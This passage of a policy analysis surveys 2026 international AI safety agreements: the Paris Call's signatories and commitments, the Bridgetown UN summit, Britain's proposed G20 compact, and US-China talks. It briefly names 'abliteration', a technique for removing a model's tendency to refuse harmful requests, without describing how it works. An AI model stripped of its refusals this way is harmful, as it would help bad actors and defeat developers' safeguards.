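President Macron hosted the second meeting on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had also signed in September. The nine companies listed include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports six countries and ten companies, the tenth being the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

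The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for non-sensitive results. Developers promised to maintain ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". This goes further than the September text in one respect, because two of the leading companies accepted it themselves. But a safety group complained that the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and outside evaluation is to take place "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which lets a developer carry on much as before.

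On access, the signatories said only that they wanted AI to be "widely available to all". The passage most relevant to sharing is about open-weight models. Developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of publishing weights, but did not say how to do so while addressing that danger.

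The published versions of the declaration differ slightly on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include it among the matters on which the signatories want immediate results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves the word out of the same sentence. This may be an editing mistake, but an inspection body would need verification more than anything else on the list.

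#### Bridgetown

The Barbados summit, co-hosted by the UN and the Barbadian government, came closest to addressing shared access. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The summit's Call to Action urged more investment in AI capacity in the global South.

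The pools resemble the UN's capacity network, and the phrase "basic level" suggests a similarly modest aim. They would suit the Malawian agronomist. A regional pool might be easier to fund than a global one, because its members would know who was likely to use it. But Xinhua mentions no sum of money, site or date.

At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His successor and the member states will have to negotiate it. Finland's government saw the summit as a continuation of the September statement, and its minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded that call, Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports.

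#### Britain's proposal

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails:

- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
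- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

Only the last of these concerns who may use AI, and its purpose is to restrict access. Burnham did offer to share the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which other countries could use to help make frontier models safe. For a government that cannot afford its own testers, this might be worth more than a vote in a distant laboratory. It is also cheap by comparison. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, about a twentieth of what the European laboratory would cost in a year.

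The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it. But President Trump told the UN in September that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", hours before Burnham presented himself at the same meeting as an "honest broker", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. That month, Trump preferred an agreement with company executives, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

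#### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that signed none of these texts, have been discussing AI with each other. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks.

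A channel for incidents could prevent a misunderstanding between the two governments, for instance if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid. It gives other countries no access to the models and no role in overseeing them. It might lead to something like MAGIC, which needs both governments, but neither has publicly offered to let the other inspect a training run.

### Which states might join

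The European laboratory's proposed founders seem the most likely to join. Eleven of them (Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain) signed the September statement and already agree that frontier AI needs more public control. But signing the statement cost them nothing, while the laboratory would cost them and their partners €10–12 billion a year at 2024 prices.

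Smaller arrangements may come first, since two governments can agree faster than thirty. On 12 November Britain and Norway announced closer cooperation on compute, defence and AI security in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway also signed both the September statement and the Paris Call. Such agreements could grow into a partnership of middle powers, although countries outside it would gain nothing until the members admitted them.

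Forethought's project would require the United States government to accept limits on American companies that it refused to endorse even in a declaration with no penalties. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and supply most of the technology. Of the other eight intended founders, six signed the September statement, the Paris Call or both: Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. New Zealand and South Korea signed neither, but they might follow their allies.
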